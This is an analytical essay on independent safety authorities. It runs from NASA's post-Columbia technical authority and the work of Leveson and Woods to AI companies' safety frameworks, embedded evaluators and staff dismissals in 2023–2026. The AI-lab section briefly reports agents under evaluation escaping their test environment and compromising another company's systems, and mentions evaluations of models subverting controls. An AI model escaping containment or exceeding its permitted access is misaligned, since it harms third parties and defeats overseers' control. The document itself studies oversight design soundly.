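The team also pointed out that the trusted agents' project duties exposed them to budget and schedule pressure, a weakness that is apparent without a simulation. The warrant holders depended on safety analyses by NASA and contractor employees outside the authority, so the same pressure could affect the information they used to make independent decisions.

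### How much the simulation can show

The 75 percent figure is not an estimate of the ITA's chance of success. The team built the model from NASA's plan for the ITA and their own experience at the agency, then chose the starting values and how much to vary them. They tested whether each part behaved sensibly, for example by checking that safety resources stayed constant when nothing put pressure on them. Such tests can reveal mistakes in a model, but they can't establish that NASA worked the way the team supposed. Varying the inputs doesn't help if an important relationship is wrong or missing. The ITA program also paid for part of the research, though the results were not especially favorable to it.

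The real ITA did not last long enough to test the simulation's predictions. The published graphs cover 1,000 months, more than eighty years, but NASA decided to redesign the authority within its first year. In the runs the team described, the authority failed by losing resources and credibility, and none involved a new administrator replacing it as part of a wider reorganization. The simulation is best understood as an account of how an overloaded authority could decline, with suggestions about what to watch.

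A later study, *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Dulac, Owens and colleagues, 2007), modeled the development of NASA's next generation of spacecraft using interviews with 44 agency employees. In the simulations, giving the safety organization more power greatly improved safety but slightly increased cost and delay. Enforcing the schedule too aggressively changed the completion time by less than 2 percent and greatly harmed safety. Giving safety work a higher priority reduced costs, because good safety advice early in the design saved engineers from redoing work later. The interviews made the model's assumptions less dependent on one team's experience, but the results still came from simulations rather than measurements of actual projects.

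These findings are relevant to an apparent inconsistency in Leveson's work. In her 2025 tutorial she says that safety and productivity "go hand in hand," but in the 2011 paper with Dulac and Marais she says that safety often conflicts with an organization's other goals. Both statements can be true over different periods. A delay costs money now, but the accident or redesign it prevents might have cost much more in ten years. The case for independence depends on the short-term conflict, because a manager who always gained from safety would have little reason to resist it.

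### Woods and the problem of being both independent and involved

David Woods of Ohio State University, who studies how organizations adapt to pressure, also advised the Columbia investigators. In his 2006 chapter *How to design a safety organization*, Woods recalls that congressional staff reviewing NASA's plans asked him how to do this. The question caught him off guard, so he started by asking why the job was difficult.

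His answer was the problem of "cold water and an empty gun." A safety organization pours cold water on a project by raising doubts that stop work. Its gun is empty because it often has little to offer when managers ask how to reduce the danger within their budget and deadline. Managers listen for a while after an accident, but they push the safety staff aside as the memory fades. Spending on safety is most important when production pressure is intense, which is also when an organization feels least able to afford it.

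Woods concluded that a safety organization must be independent, involved, informed and informative. It must be independent enough to challenge senior managers' assumptions about risk, and involved in everyday decisions such as granting waivers and defining anomalies. It must also be informed about how people actually work, which may differ from what managers imagine, and informative, meaning it uses this knowledge to direct improvements.

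Woods emphasizes that these requirements conflict. Safety staff who ask unwelcome questions can stop being invited to the meetings where people make decisions. Working near the top of the organization can separate them from daily work, while close involvement in that work can make them reluctant to challenge their colleagues. The ITA's trusted agents had been more involved, and its warrant holders more independent.

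Leveson and Woods both want safety specialists to have a real part in technical decisions, worry about isolating them, and expect success to weaken an organization's caution. Their agreement is not strong independent confirmation, however, because both advised or spoke to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board and drew heavily on the same accident.

Leveson and Woods differ more in how they would manage the conflict. Leveson tries to reduce it by dividing responsibilities so that safety engineers work with designers and program managers cannot overrule technical decisions because of cost or schedule. Woods expects tension to continue under any arrangement and predicts that senior managers will periodically try to dominate the safety organization. He therefore wants its leaders chosen from outside the normal chain of command and its funding to be independent even of headquarters, whereas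 the Board had asked headquarters to fund its proposed authority. Woods's version offers more protection from an administrator under pressure to launch, but it requires leaders to authorize a group whose purpose is to question them.

Woods would also give the safety organization substantial resources to help managers, for instance by developing training in how to respond to anomalies. This addresses the empty gun problem, which a power to refuse waivers does not. More broadly, he favors several centers of authority with overlapping powers and no single one in command. He draws on Elinor Ostrom's research on fisheries and irrigation, which found that users can often manage a shared resource without orders from above. The analogy is suggestive but loose, because fishermen can see their catch shrinking, whereas Woods himself argues that people under production pressure have trouble seeing safety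 margins erode.

### Leveson's 2026 paper

*Safety-III*, which Leveson published in January 2026, applies her approach to healthcare. She defines safety as freedom from losses that a system's stakeholders consider unacceptable, and the task as eliminating or controlling the hazards that lead to those losses. She mainly criticizes Erik Hollnagel's Safety-II, a theory that emphasizes understanding and increasing what goes right. She objects that a chemical plant can meet its production quota and release toxic chemicals on the same day, so more success of one kind need not mean less harm. She also thinks that a period without losses teaches people little and can make them overconfident, much as success gradually weakened the authority in her team's simulation.

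Her defense of specialists is the part most relevant to the design of safety units. Some writers on Safety-II expect frontline workers to anticipate and prevent harm. Leveson replies that nurses, doctors and technicians cannot carry that responsibility, because the work usually requires training in methods such as hazard analysis. She says that in most industries, safety professionals do it together with frontline workers and management. This supports her older view that safety expertise belongs close to the work. It gives less support to independence, since a hospital could hire excellent safety engineers and still let the manager responsible for its costs decide how many to keep.

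## The argument applied to AI labs' safety teams, boards and reporting lines (2023 to 2026)

AI companies are in much the same position as that hospital. They employ many safety researchers, but the executives responsible for release dates and revenue usually decide what to do about the researchers' findings. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that this leaves the companies prone to drift toward disaster even if everyone means well. It calls for safety organizations with reporting lines insulated from release timelines and the authority to delay or halt a release. Managers under pressure to ship could not override them.

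Barkett and colleagues take their title from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger accident, which described how a practice that breaks a safety norm comes to seem normal because nothing terrible has happened yet. They describe four mechanisms behind this. Pressure to produce shifts the burden of proof onto people who urge caution, and each success looks like evidence of safety. The division of labor keeps warnings from reaching people who could act on them, and overseers grow too close to those they oversee.

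Barkett and colleagues find these mechanisms in the Challenger accident, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. Boeing employees did much of the certification work that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was supposed to oversee, and FAA managers overruled their own engineers. They see a similar arrangement at AI companies, which write their own safety policies, run the tests and enforce the results on themselves.

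All three cases are disasters, chosen because investigators documented them thoroughly. Like the successful organizations the Columbia board chose, they don't show how often a given structure leads to an accident. Barkett and colleagues concede this, and also that their evidence about AI companies, such as resignations and rewritten policies, is consistent with either learning or drift. They propose checking whether revisions follow new safety information, which would suggest learning, or competitive events, which would suggest drift, but they leave that test for future work.

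### Few of the arguments start from Columbia

No published work appears to apply the Columbia board's recommendation R7.5-1 to AI companies. At least six works apply Leveson's ideas to AI or recommend them to people who work on AI, but most are about analyzing hazards, not where safety staff sit in an organization. Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) draws lessons from Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applies her method of hazard analysis to the most advanced models, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses it to study how people might lose control of AI. The Alignment Newsletter reviewed the book, and an online essay with the same title recommends it.

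The sixth work, *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to addressing authority. It lists safety reviews without veto power among the symptoms of bad incentives at AI companies. It also warns that a critic who lacks independence, information, protection or influence may only make a company look as if it is scrutinizing itself. In the experiments it cites, people assigned to play devil's advocate had limited effect when their colleagues saw the dissent as a formality. A concern is more likely to change the outcome if the organization has agreed beforehand to treat it as decisive.

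Kroll and colleagues also give an example that is awkward for admirers of the Navy's SUBSAFE program. The submarine Scorpion was lost after the Navy cut safety-critical work from its overhaul to return it to service sooner. Formal separation of powers gives little protection if people can bypass it when a mission is urgent enough.

Kroll and colleagues dismiss much of the concern about future AI catastrophes, which Barkett and colleagues take seriously. The organizational argument doesn't depend on who is right, because a company can ignore warnings about a biased medical model for the same reasons it might ignore warnings about a model that could cause a catastrophe.

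Most of these proposals go less far than the Columbia board's. Barkett and colleagues propose a power to halt releases, and so does *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, a forum post that calls for authority that is "structural, not advisory." Neither proposes a body that would own the safety requirements and have the sole power to waive them. A halt power by itself resembles the third "key" in the 2002 shuttle proposal and is weak in the same way if managers have already decided what counts as dangerous. Barkett and colleagues partly address this by requiring positive evidence of safety before each stage of a release, which makes halting the default.

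### What the companies' policies promised

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would manage severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published by then. The researchers, from the organization SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. Each score ran from 0 percent, for a practice the framework did not mention, to 100 percent. One researcher first assessed the governance criteria, and two others reviewed the scores for consistency.

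Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The median governance score was 20 percent, and Anthropic scored 49 percent, the Emirati company G42 38 percent and OpenAI 35 percent. The table shows the criteria most relevant to independence.

| Criterion | OpenAI | Anthropic | Highest score elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | 0% | 75% | 25% (Cohere, G42 and Microsoft) |
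| Committee advising management on risk | 90% | 10% | 25% (Meta and Naver) |
| Board committee overseeing risk | 90% | 25% | 90% (Naver) |
| Internal audit | 0% | 25% | 50% (Microsoft) |
| External audit | 50% | 75% | 90% (G42) |
| Protection for staff who speak up | 25% | 90% | 90% (G42) |

A company that copied the best governance provision from each of its peers would score 75 percent. The novelty of AI is a weak explanation for the low scores, because each of those provisions is already in at least one company's framework.

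The study measured companies' promises rather than their conduct, so a careful company that publishes little would score badly and one that breaks its promises could score well. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without the report of test results that its framework had led people to expect. Companies also earned credit for having a process, however poor it was. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework, which came second on governance, so that ranking deserves some caution.

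Some of the assessment is out of date. It covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, but version 3, published in February 2026, removed Anthropic's commitments to pause unilaterally. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic explained the change at length, unlike xAI, which had replaced "would" with "may" throughout its framework without explanation. In May 2026 OpenAI added a *Frontier Governance Framework* to address Californian and European law.

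### Who decides at OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies have given safety staff a formal role in decisions, but in different places. The table summarizes the arrangements in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the safety thresholds? | The company | The company, with its board's approval |
| Who can waive or rewrite them? | The company; its leaders can also decide without their safety advisers | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
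| Who declares that a model has crossed one? | The Safety Advisory Group assesses it and advises leaders | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who can stop a release? | Company leaders, or the board if it reverses them | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who pays the internal reviewers, and can dismiss them? | OpenAI | Anthropic |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has a role like the one NASA's safety office had. It reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but company leaders decide. The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above those leaders. According to The Decoder, OpenAI made it an independent oversight body, chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision if directors learn of a problem in time.

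Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is closer to one of NASA's technical warrant holders. The officer approves relevant decisions about training and deployment and checks that the policy has enough resources. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer was supposed to make decisions or challenge them. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He understands the technology, but he also helps lead the research and so has a stake in its progress. The Columbia investigators had criticized a similar overlap at the Johnson Space Center.

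Anthropic gave the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to elect some of the company's directors. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company sent the trust reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and informed it of a deployment decision before going ahead. The company also consulted the trust about changes to the policy, but the policy didn't give the trust a vote on releases.

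The largest difference from R7.5-1 is that each company can rewrite its own thresholds. A waiver leaves the requirement in place and records the exception, whereas a revision can remove the requirement altogether. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* gives an example. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level before training models that needed the third. It applied the third level to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and according to the post it had still not defined the fourth in April 2026. The promise may have been unrealistic, and a new field does need to revise its rules, but under R7.5-1 the people who wanted to proceed would not also have controlled the revision.

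OpenAI's conduct in 2026 complicates the pessimistic view. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of their test environment and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that a forthcoming model might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking, and said that safeguards would guide the pace of development. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, a central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

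OpenAI's managers did declare an anomaly and stop work, even though this hurt the company somewhat. An independent authority would matter more when they preferred not to do so. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out that the public knew about the summer's hacking failures at AI companies only because the companies chose to disclose them. Freedman runs Fathom, whose staff also work on proposals for outside auditing, so he has an interest in that solution, but the observation is hard to dispute.

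### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to test a model mostly in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which testers cannot see by examining the model. Earlier in 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had used internal models and private information from several companies to review those companies. METR could disclose only the private information that the companies approved, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

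In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. The company compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. The comparison is a little generous, because METR can only publish its findings, whereas a bank examiner works for a government that can punish the bank.

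OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on September 12 to match Anthropic's plan for employee-level access, but the terms OpenAI announced on November 16 were narrower. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work within agreed scopes. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

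Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo says OpenAI agreed to let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

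NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that the pilot fell short but praised the choice of organizations and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do it.

These evaluators address some of the weaknesses that Woods identified in safety organizations, since they can be informed about daily work without depending on the company for promotion. But they are still observers who don't set either company's thresholds, and a critical report would stop a release only if somebody else acted on it. An evaluator who visits for six weeks also has little chance to notice the slow decline that Leveson's team simulated. Their right to describe the restrictions on their work is valuable because it helps readers judge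 how much to trust a clean report.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

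The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public accounts don't settle who was right. A company that holds dangerous technology needs rules about confidential information, and working on safety can't exempt someone from them. But OpenAI wrote the rules, investigated the alleged breach and decided the penalty, so a colleague would find it hard to tell even a justified dismissal from retaliation. That uncertainty can make people cautious about what they tell an evaluator.

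Formal protection was already weak. Stelling and colleagues had scored OpenAI 25 percent on speaking up because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but included no commitment against retaliation. In its policy, Anthropic promised protection from retaliation, anonymous reporting to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and a route to the board for complaints about that officer. Nobody has publicly tested those promises in a comparable dispute.

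An appeals process like NASA's is of limited use to someone who has already lost their job. A stronger safeguard would give the final decision on dismissing safety staff to someone outside management, perhaps a board committee. OpenAI's November terms for its assessors include a protocol for discussions with employees. Such clear rules would help both sides, since Korbak's dispute was partly about which conversations his job permitted.

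### Objections and replies

AI has few settled technical requirements for an independent safety authority to own. Engineers can measure the erosion of a rubber seal, but they often can't tell whether a model's odd behavior is a warning or a harmless quirk. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough, as an aspiration. It acknowledged that they are difficult to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

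This is the best objection to copying NASA's model directly, but it doesn't apply to every requirement. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and it thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing certain kinds of training. An authority could already own such rules and decide on exceptions. Under R7.5-1, the authority's job also included developing standards. But where the science is too weak to set a clear threshold, the authority would have to use judgment, and managers would have more reason to contest its decisions.

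Separation can also leave safety staff out of touch. A commenter on the newsletter Hyperdimensional contrasted Anthropic, where they said safety is the whole company's work, with OpenAI's former superalignment team, which studied how to control AI more capable than people. The commenter thought that team had regarded the rest of the company as accountable to it. This is one person's impression of two companies, so it is weak evidence. Leveson's principle that safety staff should be independent of managers but not of engineering is meant to keep them from losing touch. The early missile programs showed that making safety everyone's job has its own risk.

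A harder problem is that an internal unit still answers to the chief executive. OpenAI's board, set up to put the company's mission before profit, dismissed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. An article in Lawfare cites OpenAI as a sign that even a board with formal power over the chief executive may not be enough, and argues for independent safety functions at both board and team level. In *Independence and Safety*, Koopman similarly argues that a robotaxi design team needs independent oversight, and that the manufacturer does too, in case its safety team gives in to pressure to approve a release.

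NASA never solved this problem either. An internal authority can still force a disagreement up to higher management and put it on record. Barkett and colleagues would require managers to answer safety objections in writing and the company to report findings externally. A chief executive could still overrule the authority, but would have to do so openly.

AI companies also face competition. NASA could delay a shuttle without another agency launching it first, but a company that waits may only hand the lead to a less careful rival. OpenAI has made this argument, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), and wants developers to agree on common thresholds. The Apollo post counters that NASA stopped for twenty months after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967 and still beat the Soviet Union to the moon. But one case doesn't show that competitors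 can usually pause without losing.

OpenAI's short pauses in 2026 are better evidence that a leading company can withstand some delay, though they are weak evidence about a year's delay. The objection is also more about when to use the power to stop than about who should hold it. An authority that has to weigh a rival's progress in each decision is again under schedule pressure. Leaders could instead make that trade-off themselves and acknowledge that they are overriding a safety judgment. Some companies' frameworks already measure risk relative to what competitors have released, which Stelling and colleagues warn could let the whole industry lower its standards.

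These limits lead many people to want outside regulation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent auditors with deep access to private information, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and companies. Companies paying their own auditors is the funding problem that GAO found at NASA in 1990, and the paper calls for urgent work on alternatives. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all later became assessors at OpenAI. These contributors know the practical difficulties well, but their organizations could benefit from the proposal.

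OpenAI supports mandatory national safety requirements and California bills on independent assessment and standards for AI auditors. California can already fine a company up to $1 million for violating the framework that the company published. Because the company writes the framework, the fine gives it a reason to promise less.

Outside rules would help with competition and the chief executive's control, which a company cannot fix alone, but companies would still need independent people inside. The FAA had legal authority over Boeing and still relied on Boeing's employees for much of the analysis. An AI regulator would have a greater shortage of expertise than the FAA, because most of the people who understand the newest models work for the companies that build them.
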